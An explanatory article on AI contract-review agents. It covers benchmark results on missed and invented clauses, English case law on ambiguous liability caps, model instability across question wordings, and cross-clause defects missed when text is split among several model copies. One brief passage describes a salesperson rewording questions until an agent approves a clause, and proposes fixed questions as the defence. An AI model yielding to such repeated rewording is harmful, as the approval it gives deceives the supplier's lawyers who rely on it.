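| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.472 | 7.1% | Roughly 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.458 | 2.5% | Roughly 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 0.506 | 1.1% | Roughly 50% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 0.475 | 0.303 | 30.6% | Roughly 5% |
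| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.0% | Roughly 85% |

The final column is an estimate from the published F1 and F2 scores (F2 gives recall more weight). The paper is unclear about what the false "no related clause" rate is a percentage of. It is probably a percentage of the questions that did have a clause, since 30.6% of all questions would be more than the number that had one.

Gemma's 0.0% rate of false absences, which Liu and colleagues call impressive, came from quoting something for nearly every question, whether or not the contract contained an answer. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the model also recognises when a clause really is missing. GPT-4.1 made the two errors at more balanced rates. Its recall works out at about 69%, so most of its misses were incomplete quotations rather than false reports that a clause was missing. An incomplete quotation can be just as harmful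 if it omits an exception to the cap.

The researchers broke the results down by category for only two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on governing law, but both models scored near zero on uncapped liability. The paper's discussion gives no score for liability caps. CUAD's uncapped-liability category includes any clause that lifts a cap for a particular kind of breach, as clause 12.2 does in the payroll contract. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 of all 19 models, so a supplier choosing by F1 would have picked it without learning that it almost always failed on uncapped liability.

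The cap category includes deadlines for bringing claims as well as limits on the amount payable, so a tool could correctly answer "yes" for a contract with no monetary cap.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all four of their models in the test with newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the trade-off between missing clauses and inventing them appears in later tests too.

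### Finding clauses that aren't there

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) examined false findings on the same 102 contracts. The system was a version of RoBERTa, an older language model that selects passages from a document instead of writing answers. Tekin set it to favour recall, aiming to find 90% of the marked passages in a separate sample of contracts. On the test contracts it found 82.2%, but its precision was only 8.2%. It returned text for 1,335 (45.4%) of the 2,938 questions that had no marked answer.

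| Category | Contracts with the clause | Precision | Recall | Contracts without the clause for which it returned text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing law | 83 | 96.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Cap on liability | 44 | 31.4% | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| Uncapped liability | 13 | 8.3% | 81.2% | 32.6% |

Recall is similar in all three categories, but precision falls sharply as the clause becomes rarer. Only 13 contracts contained uncapped liability, so a few different contracts could change that row considerably. The perfect result for governing law is also based on little evidence, because only 19 contracts lacked the clause. Tekin calculates that the true rate of false findings could be as high as about 17%.

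A single rate can be misleading, as the result for source-code escrow clauses shows. Under these clauses, a third party holds a program's code. The system returned nothing for any of the 102 contracts, so it had no false findings, but it missed the only contract that contained the clause.

Tekin doesn't claim that these rates apply to current models, and the high-recall setting made many false findings likely. Some of these findings may have been correct, because a category counts as absent in CUAD if the annotators marked nothing, and no lawyer rechecked the apparent errors.

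### Newer models and the step of reading

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested more recent models on all 510 CUAD contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and reported 11.8% of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% but reported 19.1% of the absent ones as present. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.0%, but it missed 52.8% of the clauses whose main content was a number, so a supplier that chose by overall accuracy would have picked the model most likely to miss a liability cap.

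Whether inventing a clause is worse than missing one depends on the clause. If an agent invents a cap or misses a carve-out, the supplier may accept unlimited liability without knowing it. Missing a cap or inventing a carve-out will probably just lead to an unnecessary escalation. A supplier should test separately how often an agent invents caps and how often it misses carve-outs.

Even when the models correctly found a clause, they misreported its content 65–74% of the time for numbers and obligations, and 29–35% of the time for dates and periods. These rates are high partly because an answer that left out a single exception was marked wrong. A single language model also marked every answer, and nobody checked its verdicts against a lawyer's. The difference between types of clause is more credible than the rates, because it appeared in all four models.

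The researchers then had several copies of a smaller model challenge and defend each finding. This cut the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the number with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. Having copies of the same model argue seems to help establish whether a clause exists, but not what it means.

In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues tested a product from their employer, Onit, against general-purpose models on 24 contracts. The scores below are F1 scores.

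| Field | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing law | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Limitations of liability | 0.720 | 0.811 | 0.933 |
| Annual contract value | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.435 |

Clause 12.1 of the payroll contract sets the cap at a year's fees, so an agent that misreads the annual value will also get the cap wrong in dollars. Some of the low scores may be due to the marking, which didn't convert sums of money to a common format. The study also provides little evidence about how well agents notice missing fields, because the researchers used contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields.

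### LegalOn's benchmark

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) is a vendor's test of its own product. It consists of 3,282 comparisons between a LegalOn contract review and one by a general-purpose model. The reviews covered 21 guidelines, or requirements that a contract must meet. A separate language model, which was not told which system had written each review, chose the better one. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and LegalOn counted the result as a tie if the choice changed.

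LegalOn's product ranked first on all 21 guidelines. It led the next system by 87 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of decided comparisons. LegalOn attributes most of the general-purpose models' mistakes to five kinds of check, in which the models find the right topic but miss a detail.

| Kind of check | LegalOn's example | A similar check in the payroll contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
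| Exact wording | A tenant must be able to assign a lease without consent | Clause 12.1 must limit total liability, not liability per claim |
| Numeric threshold | A sponsor must have at least 30 days to review a manuscript | The cap must be no more than 24 months' fees |
| Cross-reference | A statement of work must refer to the master agreement | The agent must read clause 9 to understand clause 12.2 |
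| Joined conditions | A statement of work must be fully signed and must incorporate the master agreement | A lawyer must have checked the governing law for this type of contract and for the current period |
| Absence | An NDA must define why the parties are sharing information | No provision outside clause 12 may remove the cap |

The list is a useful set of test cases, but the ranking has a serious weakness because the general-purpose models received the contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's product ran about 21 separate checks. LegalOn attributes its lead to both its legal training and this division of the work, but it didn't separate the two by also giving a general-purpose model one guideline at a time. A customer could do that without buying LegalOn's product, and the benchmark doesn't show how much of the lead would remain.

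The results also measure only the judge's preference. A judge can prefer the better of two wrong reviews, so a 62% win rate doesn't measure how often LegalOn's product would miss an uncapped liability. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. LegalOn reports that on the NDA guideline the judge preferred its review in 74% of comparisons, or 2.4 times as often as the other model's, but 74% would be about 2.8 times as often.

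In *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*, an article sponsored by LegalOn, the company's chief executive, Lewis, concedes that buyers still need to test a system on their own contracts and playbooks.

### Checking for absence item by item

LegalOn reports that legal experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts and largely agreed with them, but other research gives reason to doubt a model's judgement about absence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one containing an error. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. These results are a reason for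 caution about LegalOn's test, but they may not carry over to it, because it involved contracts and its judge had two reviews to compare.

Rewording the instructions and taking votes among judges didn't solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two methods built this way still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A playbook can provide a similar list of what to check in a contract. "Does any provision limit the supplier's total liability?" is a better question for an agent than "Is anything missing?" because it specifies what to look for. This may partly explain why LegalOn's separate checks did well.

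An agent should also record which documents it read and which passages came closest to answering each question. If the agent reports that a clause is missing, a lawyer can then check this without repeating the whole search.

Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. Contracts can cause the same problem. If the payroll customer had deleted clause 12.1 but left clause 12.2, the contract would still contain the words "Clause 12.1 does not apply to clause 9". An agent searching for a cap could take that sentence as evidence of one, even though the clause that set the cap was gone.

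## Ambiguous clauses

An agent that has found the right clause still has to work out what it means. Most clauses cause little trouble, but some leave doubt because a term is vague, a term has two definite meanings, or the contract doesn't address the question.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and silence

A vague term clearly covers some cases but has no sharp boundary. In the contract disputed in *Triple Point Technology, Inc v PTT Public Company Ltd* (UK Supreme Court, 2021), a software supplier promised to use its "best effort and professional abilities" to finish the first phase within 460 days. A supplier that assigned nobody to the project would break that promise, but nobody can say exactly how much effort would be enough. "Reasonable efforts" and "promptly" have the same problem. Parties often choose such words because they can't predict what the work will require. Studying the wording for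 longer won't reveal a boundary, but a reviewer can replace the term with a number or accept the uncertainty.

An ambiguous term has two or more definite meanings. Suppose a contract lets a customer "terminate on 30 days' notice after the first year". If the customer has to wait a year before giving notice, it can leave on day 395 at the earliest. If only the termination has to fall after the first year, the customer can give notice in the twelfth month and leave as soon as the second year begins. A court would have to choose between the two readings.

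The parties to a contract may leave a gap in it deliberately. Suppose the payroll contract doesn't say who pays if a change in tax law forces the supplier to rewrite its software. Both companies may have noticed this and left it alone because raising it would have reopened the discussion about price.

The general law often fills such gaps, which can be expensive for one party. Triple Point's contract required it to pay its customer, PTT, a daily sum for late work until PTT accepted the work, but didn't cover work that Triple Point never finished. Triple Point argued that it owed the daily sum only for work it had completed late, which came to $154,662, while PTT claimed $3,459,278. The court unanimously agreed with PTT, because such damages ordinarily accrue until the contract ends and the parties didn't need to spell that out. An agent therefore needs the default rule under the governing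 law before it can treat a gap as harmless.

### How English courts choose a reading

English judges ask what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood the words to mean. The High Court's *Drax Energy Solutions Limited (formerly Haven Power Limited) v Wipro Limited* (2023) summarises the method. A judge starts with the natural meaning of the words and reads them alongside the rest of the contract, its purpose, and the facts both parties knew when they signed. The judge ignores what either party privately intended. If two readings are possible, the judge can prefer the one that makes better business sense, but can't rewrite a clear clause because it was a bad bargain.

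The traditional rule is that courts read doubtful words against the party relying on them. English judges now reach a similar result by reasoning instead that people don't normally give up valuable rights without saying so clearly. In *Nobahar-Cookson v Hut Group* (2016), a share-sale agreement required the buyer to notify the seller of a claim within 20 days of "becoming aware of the matter". The Court of Appeal found the phrase unclear and read the restriction narrowly, so the buyer's notice was in time. Judges use this principle only if the wording, context and purpose don't give a sufficiently clear answer.

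### Drax v Wipro: one cap or several

Drax, an energy supplier, hired Wipro to provide a new billing and customer management system. The project went badly. Drax ended the contract in 2019 and claimed about £31 million. Clause 33.2 limited Wipro's "total liability" to 150% of the charges for the 12 months before "the claim first arose". If the claim arose in the first year, the limit was 150% of the estimated charges for a full year. The first year's charges were £7,671,118, which gives a limit of about £11.5 million.

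Wipro said that this limit covered all of Drax's claims together. Drax said that each claim had its own limit.

| Reading | Calculation | Most that Drax could recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One total cap | All claims share £11.5 million | About £11.5 million |
| A cap for each claim | £9.8 million for poor quality and £9.7 million for delay, each below its own £11.5 million cap, plus £3.78 million of the £12 million claimed for termination | About £23 million |

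Drax's claim for misrepresentation overlapped with the other three, so it didn't raise the total.

Mr Justice Waksman found some support for both readings. The words "the claim" could mean that each claim needed its own calculation. Clause 33.2 was also "subject to" clause 33.3, which allowed at least £20 million for data-protection breaches. That would be odd if clause 33.2 already limited everything to £11.5 million.

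However, clause 33.2 referred to "total liability" and didn't add "for each claim". Clause 33.3 used the same wording about when the claim first arose, and both companies agreed that it set a single cap. Clause 33.1 set a limit "per event", so the parties knew how to write a limit that applied more than once. The judge decided that clause 33.2 set a single cap. He saw nothing commercially absurd in a limit of £11.5 million, even if Drax could have protected itself better.

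The judge also considered what would count as a claim if Drax were right. Drax mainly argued that every cause of action, meaning every set of facts that entitles someone to a remedy, was a claim. By Wipro's calculation, the caps could then have totalled £132 million, under a contract for which Drax had paid £4.9 million. The judge rejected that meaning because it would have made the cap of little use, and said he would have recognised four claims.

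After a full hearing, the judge accepted that Drax's reading was "at least possible", though wrong, and did not consider the language ultimately ambiguous. A company deciding whether to sign needs to know when a second reading is possible, because its opponent could spend years arguing for it.

The words "total" and "aggregate" don't establish whether a contract has one cap or several either. In *Royal Devon and Exeter NHS Trust v ATOS* (2017), which the High Court discusses, a contract limited the supplier's "aggregate liability" for a hospital software system. The trial judge found one cap, but the Court of Appeal found two, one for claims arising in the first year and another for later claims. A program that reported a single cap whenever it found "total" or "aggregate" would have misread this contract, although it would have been right about Wipro's.

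### Triple Point v PTT: what "negligence" meant

PTT, a Thai company, hired Triple Point to supply software for commodity trading. Article 12.3 of their contract limited Triple Point's total liability to the price it had received, which was $1,038,000. The article's final sentence removed the limit for "liability resulting from fraud, negligence, gross negligence or wilful misconduct".

The trial judge found that Triple Point had caused the delays by planning and staffing the project carelessly, in breach of its contractual promise to use reasonable skill and care. If "negligence" included breaking that promise, the cap didn't apply. Triple Point argued that the cap still applied because the word covered only carelessness that was a separate wrong under tort law, which deals with harm that people cause one another whether or not they have a contract.

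PTT's damages came to about $14.7 million before any cap, and each court reached a different result.

| Court | Did the carve-out cover careless breach of contract? | Most that Triple Point would owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Court | No, but damages for delay fell outside the cap for another reason | $4.5 million |
| Court of Appeal | No | $1.0 million |
| Supreme Court | Yes, by three votes to two | About $14.7 million |

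The majority in the UK Supreme Court gave "negligence" its usual legal meaning, which includes a careless breach of contract. Article 12.3 dealt only with liability under the contract, so a carve-out for separate torts would have had no effect. No one could give a realistic example of such a tort either. The Court of Appeal had suggested damage to wiring that injured PTT's staff, but Triple Point delivered its software electronically and had no reason to touch the wiring.

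Lord Sales and Lord Hodge disagreed. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, they thought the clause was mainly meant to limit Triple Point's liability for ordinary failures in its core work, and that removing careless work from the cap would effectively nullify it. The majority replied that the cap still covered strict promises, such as the promise to supply software without defects, which Triple Point could break without being careless. Lady Arden accepted that the argument for the narrow reading would have been stronger if careful service had been the core of the contract.

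Across the three courts, six of the nine judges preferred the reading that lost. An agent trained to predict how most judges would read a clause could have approved this one with high confidence and exposed the supplier to liability of 14 times the cap.

### Two readings of the payroll contract

Clause 12.1 of the payroll contract limits the supplier's "total liability" to the fees paid in "the 12 months before the claim arose". Like Wipro's clause, it combines "total liability" with "the claim" and doesn't say whether several claims share one limit. It therefore may not match the playbook, which accepts up to 24 months' fees in total.

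Suppose the customer brings three capped claims, each worth at least $200,000. If they share one cap, the supplier owes at most $200,000, which is within the playbook's limit of $400,000. If each claim has its own cap, the supplier could owe $600,000, or 36 months' fees. The clause therefore meets a rule requiring a cap of at most 24 months' fees on the first reading but not on the second. Most programs would find the words "12 months" and mark the rule as met without resolving the ambiguity.

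A separate cap for each claim would be difficult to approve even if the customer seemed unlikely to bring three, because nobody knows at signing how many claims there will be. Two claims would total exactly $400,000, which is within the limit, but a third would exceed it. The meaning of "claim" is also uncertain. If one software fault produces three incorrect monthly payrolls, the customer could count that as one claim or three.

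*Drax* makes a single cap the more likely reading under English law, but the judge relied partly on neighbouring clauses in Wipro's contract that the payroll contract doesn't contain. The customer has also replaced English law with German law, so an English decision doesn't settle the question.

### Why not ask the model?

The quickest solution would be to ask a language model which reading is correct and apply the playbook to that reading. Some American judges have tried something similar. In *Snell v United Specialty Insurance*, a dispute about whether "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning.

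*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer such questions consistently. It used 138 invented scenarios based on real insurance policies, in which a term such as "accessory" or "landscaping" decided whether the policy covered a loss. The study put each question to fifteen models in nine wordings, without changing the policy or the facts. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or reversed two multiple-choice options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or was not covered.

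The test put 138 scenarios to 15 models, using different wordings of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, the model answered "covered" for at least one wording and "not covered" for at least one other. With the plain yes-or-no wording, three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, so even a consistent answer could have little to do with the contract.

The headline number understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, because a single different answer out of nine counted as inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 scenarios, though it gave the same answer to all nine in only five. Some wordings were also confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only 33% of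 cases.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion, and its output could predict the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people agreed.

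Most of the 15 models were small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. Newer models may do better. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and others found GPT-5 in reasoning mode relatively consistent across wordings, although its answers still didn't match people's well. Current models also make mistakes about contracts for other reasons. In *Thomson*, ten large models scored between 68% and 77% on contract understanding, but those scores don't measure whether rewording a question changes the answer.

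A model can also change its answer when the question is worded the same way. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave three commercial models summaries of 500 legal disputes and asked which side should win. They asked each question repeatedly and called a model unstable on it if its answer ever changed. The models were unstable on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. One of them, Gemini 1.5, was less stable on longer questions, which would be a serious weakness in contract review.

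Unstable answers are a poor test of whether a clause is ambiguous. All three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, when about 11 or 12 would be expected if their instability were unrelated. The overlap suggests that some questions are hard for every model, but most of the instability was limited to one model. A supplier that escalated every clause on which its model gave unstable answers would send lawyers many clear clauses and could still miss ambiguous ones.

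Better consistency would solve only part of the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to the assumption that a disputed term such as "landscaping" has one correct interpretation for a model to supply. The objection is especially strong before signing, when the supplier needs to know whether it could accept each reading and doesn't yet need to know which would win in court.

Users can also get around the playbook by rewording questions. A salesperson who wants the payroll contract signed could keep asking "Does clause 12.1 cap total liability?" until the agent answers yes. The supplier can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and including one that tests the opposite reading, such as "Could each claim have its own limit?"

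### Testing every plausible reading

A safer agent would apply the playbook to every plausible reading:

1. Find the words on which each playbook position depends. For a cap, these include the amount, the period and the claims that count towards it.
2. List the plausible readings. Write each one out as a clause that leaves no doubt, and quote the contract language that supports it.
3. Apply the playbook to each reading, and record any assumptions, such as the number of claims.
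4. Approve only if every reading passes. Otherwise, propose clearer wording and repeat the test, or escalate the clause with the readings and their results.

The agent doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity if every reading leads to the same decision. Suppose clause 12.1 doesn't say whether "fees" includes a 20% sales tax. The cap would be $200,000 without the tax and $240,000 with it. Both amounts are below $400,000, so the ambiguity is no reason to refuse approval. Similarly, if the customer added Triple Point's carve-out for negligence, the agent wouldn't need to decide what "negligence" meant, because uncapped liability for negligence of either kind is unacceptable under the playbook.

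The doubt about separate caps does change the result, so the agent should propose a small redline: "The Supplier's total liability *for all claims together* shall not exceed the fees paid in the 12 months before the *first* claim arose." The supplier would then owe at most $200,000 on capped claims, however many the customer brought. The cap would still be zero if the first claim arose before the customer had paid anything. That would satisfy the playbook, which sets only a maximum, but the customer might reasonably object. Wipro's contract avoided this problem by basing the cap on an estimate of a full year's charges.

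A vague term such as "reasonable efforts" has too many possible readings to list, so the agent should check whether the clause is acceptable under the most demanding standard the other side could plausibly argue for. If the contract doesn't address an issue, the agent should apply the default rule under the governing law, and escalate if no lawyer has supplied that rule.

Ten independent phrases with two readings each give a contract 1,024 possible interpretations. The agent can reduce this number by ignoring phrases that can't affect a playbook position, but it can't always test clauses separately, because clauses that are clear individually can still conflict with each other.

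The procedure also depends on a complete list of readings. If neither the agent nor a lawyer thinks of the reading that a court later adopts, every listed reading may pass and the approval will still be wrong. Asking the model to argue for the customer and then, separately, for the supplier should produce a fuller list than asking it what the clause means.

### Can any clause be made to look ambiguous?

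A determined lawyer can find ambiguity in almost any sentence. If the agent has to confirm that every conceivable reading of a clause is acceptable, it may escalate every contract and save no time.

The agent can rule out many readings by checking a few conditions. A plausible reading must fit the contract's wording and be consistent with its other clauses. It also shouldn't leave the clause without a purpose, which was the main problem with Drax's attempt to give every cause of action its own cap. English judges similarly refuse to search for drafting faults as an excuse to depart from the natural meaning.

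But these conditions should be less strict than the test a court uses to reach its final decision. Lord Leggatt, who was in the majority in *Triple Point*, thought that "negligence" could not reasonably bear the narrow meaning, yet six judges had accepted that meaning. If the agent discarded every reading it thought a court would probably reject, it would again be predicting which reading the court would choose.

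The objection is correct that someone has to decide how much doubt is too much. The legal department can reduce this work by deciding once how to treat common wording under a particular governing law, and recording the decision. The supplier can also correct clause 12.1 in its template, which would remove the doubt from later contracts that keep the new text.

Before relying on the procedure, the supplier could run it on 100 contracts it has already signed and ask a lawyer to examine each escalation. If most of the doubts are far-fetched, the conditions are too loose. The lawyer should also read a sample of the contracts that passed, because a low number of escalations could mean that the agent is overlooking possible readings.

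## How clauses change one another's effect

A contract can violate an organisation's playbook even when every clause is clear and passes its own rule, because one clause can change the effect of another. A cross-clause defect is a fault that two or more clauses create together, though each is sound on its own.

The payroll contract contains one. The choice of German law and the doubt about separate caps are different problems, so assume for now that the parties have restored English law and agreed on a single cap. An agent that checks one clause at a time would report these results:

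| Clause | Result when read alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1, definition of Confidential Information | Passes: the wording is the supplier's own, and the playbook has no position on it |
| 9, indemnity | Passes: it promises payment but doesn't remove a cap |
| 12.1, cap | Passes: 12 months' fees is below the limit of 24 |
| 12.2, carve-out | Passes: the wording is the supplier's own, and the indemnity in its template covered only intellectual-property claims, which the playbook allows to be uncapped |

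Suppose the supplier leaves the customer's pay records unprotected and a hacker copies them. The records are Customer Data, so clause 1 makes them Confidential Information. Letting them leak breaches confidentiality, so clause 9(b) obliges the supplier to cover all the resulting losses. Clause 12.2 removes the liability cap for everything in clause 9. The supplier has therefore accepted uncapped liability for data breaches, which are not among the three kinds of claim for which its playbook allows it.

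The customer's edit changed the effect of clause 12.2 without changing its words. A document comparison would highlight the new text in clause 9 and nothing in clause 12, so a lawyer who read only the tracked edits would see no change to the liability terms.

Clauses 9 and 12.2 are enough to show that liability for breaches of confidentiality is uncapped, which already breaks the playbook. But a manager thinking of a leaked price list might grant an exception. Only clause 1 shows that the exception would also cover every employee's pay records. A stricter agent would escalate clause 9(b) because the customer added it and the playbook has no position on confidentiality. The person who received it would still have to read clauses 1 and 12.2 to see that liability for leaked pay records would be uncapped.

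Clauses can also make one another safer. Clause 12.1 would limit the Supplier's total liability to a year's fees even if another clause said "The Supplier shall compensate the Customer for all losses caused by late payroll runs". An agent that read that sentence alone would mistake it for unlimited liability and escalate it unnecessarily.

### How one clause reaches another

Six common devices connect clauses. The examples below are invented, and the last four are not in the payroll contract as it stands.

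| Device | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Widens or narrows every clause that uses the term | Clause 1 brings Customer Data within Confidential Information |
| Carve-out | Takes a kind of loss or claim outside the cap | Clause 12.2 lifts the cap for clause 9 |
| Cross-reference | Makes one clause depend on another's number | The customer inserts a clause before the indemnity, which becomes clause 10, but the carve-out still refers to clause 9 |
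| Precedence clause | Decides which text prevails in a conflict | A data-protection schedule that promises full compensation prevails over the main agreement |
| Incorporated document | Adds terms from outside the contract | The contract adopts the customer's online security policy, which makes the supplier pay for every breach |
| Later amendment | Changes the contract after approval | A letter signed in the second year adds "loss of data" to clause 9 |

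An agent can't assess an incorporated document that it hasn't received. Its approval of the original contract also doesn't cover a letter that the parties sign a year later, even if the letter changes only three words.

A model can easily miss a definition because many AI tools don't give it the whole contract. They use retrieval, which means they search for passages that resemble the question and pass on only those. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested retrieval on contracts from the CUAD collection and found that only 29% to 44% of the returned sets of passages included the relevant definition.

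One distribution agreement required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", a term that covered only the names listed in an exhibit. The researchers asked whether the distributor had to report a similar name that wasn't on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it had the definition. Nothing in the reporting clause suggests that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, so a careful reader of that clause alone could make the same mistake.

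The models gave little sign that they were missing anything. In a separate test with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly without the definitions. On 93 of those questions, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. When a familiar word had a new meaning, the model's stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. A supplier therefore shouldn't rely on a model to ask for a definition when it needs one. A program can attach the definitions to every question instead.

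Supplying the definitions helps, but less than one might expect. GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong without them. Adding them corrected 163 of those errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Wu and Xiao suggest that some definitions depend on other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer was in a redacted exhibit. The figures are rough because models wrote the questions and the answer key. When two models checked 20 of the contract answers against the source, they both supported only 13.

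### Why an agent can't check every combination

A contract with 120 clauses contains 120 × 119 ÷ 2 = 7,140 pairs of clauses. A lawyer who spent one minute on each pair would need 119 hours. A program could check the pairs faster, but checking pairs would not reveal the whole data-breach defect, which involves three clauses. The same contract contains 120 × 119 × 118 ÷ 6 = 280,840 groups of three, and finding a defect that also involved a schedule or an amendment would require checking even larger groups.

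In most of these combinations, the clauses don't affect one another. For example, the notice clause rarely affects the price. Lawyers read the whole contract and follow the connections that matter. The practical question is whether an AI system can do the same.

### One reader or five

Some AI systems split a long document among several copies of a model, then combine their findings into one report. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) measured how many cross-clause defects such a system misses.

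The study used four documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, a technical specification for a clinical system, and another for a cloud service. Fukui planted 16 contradictions, four in each document. Each was between two distant sections that were sound when read separately. In the software agreement, one section capped an indemnity at 200% and another left data breaches uncapped, which resembles the payroll defect. In another contradiction, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another sent termination disputes to a court in Tokyo.

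In one condition, a single copy of the model read the whole document. In the other, five copies each read different sections and the system merged their reviews. No copy was told that the document had been split. One of the nine models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making ten configurations. Each configuration reviewed every flawed document ten times, giving it 160 chances to report a contradiction. It also reviewed clean versions of the documents 24 times to measure false alarms.

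| Configuration | Missed by one reader | Missed by five readers | False alarms by five readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
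| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Nine configurations missed between 20.6% and 38.1% of the contradictions when one reader had the whole document, and between 73.8% and 100% when five readers each had part of it. Llama missed nearly everything even with the whole document, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of dividing the text. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.7, but it cannot recover the contents of a section the reader never received.

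With five readers, the configuration that missed the fewest contradictions also raised the most false alarms. The 9.4% false-alarm rate for Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning is calculated per possible contradiction, and 6 of its 24 reviews of clean documents contained at least one false alarm. GPT-5 reported contradictions slightly more often in clean documents than in flawed ones, so its warnings in this condition did not help identify flawed documents. The published table doesn't give false alarms for single readers, so their advantage may be smaller than it looks.

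A more serious fault in the study was that the section labels telling the five readers what to review came from an earlier experiment and didn't match these documents. Fukui found the mistake before submitting the paper and repeated the test with correct labels, sending the two halves of each contradiction to different readers. Detection fell from 87.5% with one reader to 15.0% with five, so wrong labels can't be the main explanation for the drop. But this second test used only Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning and only two documents, the prospectus and the clinical specification, neither of which is a commercial contract of the kind the payroll supplier signs.

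Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each review had identified a contradiction. It had the answer key, which made this much easier than finding the contradiction, but it read only the first 8,000 characters of each review. The corpus is also small, with only 16 defects. Repeating a review ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't test the model on new kinds of defect.

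The transcripts suggest that dividing the text wasn't the only cause. In one review of the software agreement, an Opus 4.7 agent's private notes listed terms from several sections that all favoured the same party, so the agent evidently knew about more than one part of the document. Yet the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. In another review, Grok-4's agents spent their closing turns discussing whether an absent colleague would speak. A contract-review product that only merges written findings might behave differently.

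Even so, the drop is too large and too consistent to dismiss. A company buying a review agent should ask the vendor whether any single reader receives the whole contract, because the final report may look just as complete if none does. The company can also plant a defect like the one in the payroll contract and see whether the product finds it.

### Dividing the questions instead of the text

These results don't count against checking one guideline at a time, as LegalOn's product does, because that method divides the list of questions, whereas the system in Fukui's study divided the document. An agent can put 21 questions to a model in 21 separate requests and include all 120 clauses in each one. Processing the contract 21 times costs more, but it keeps each carve-out together with the indemnity it refers to.

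The questions also have to be about the combined effect of the clauses. Asking "Is clause 12.2 acceptable?" directs the model to one clause, even when the rest of the contract is available. To answer "For which kinds of loss does no cap limit what the supplier pays?", the model has to combine clauses 1, 9 and 12. The supplier's playbook already takes this approach, listing the claims for which uncapped liability is acceptable without mentioning any particular clause. A developer who turned that position into a rule for the liability clause alone would again miss how other clauses change its effect.

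When a deal has too many schedules to fit in one request, the agent has to divide the text, but it can give every reader the definitions, liability clauses and precedence clause along with its assigned part. Fukui's results are consistent with this remedy. In the repeated test, five readers found 25% of the contradictions in the clinical specification but only 5% in the prospectus. Some related sections of the specification may have gone to the same reader.

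### What models miss with the whole contract

Giving one reader the whole contract removes one cause of failure, but every configuration in the study still missed at least a fifth of the contradictions. Two benchmarks also test how well models find faults in a complete contract.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant faults in existing contracts, creating over 7,500 altered versions. The faults were ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and inconsistencies. Each kind could conflict with either another part of the contract or the law, making ten types. Three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the alterations and accepted 98.58% of those as meaningful contradictions.

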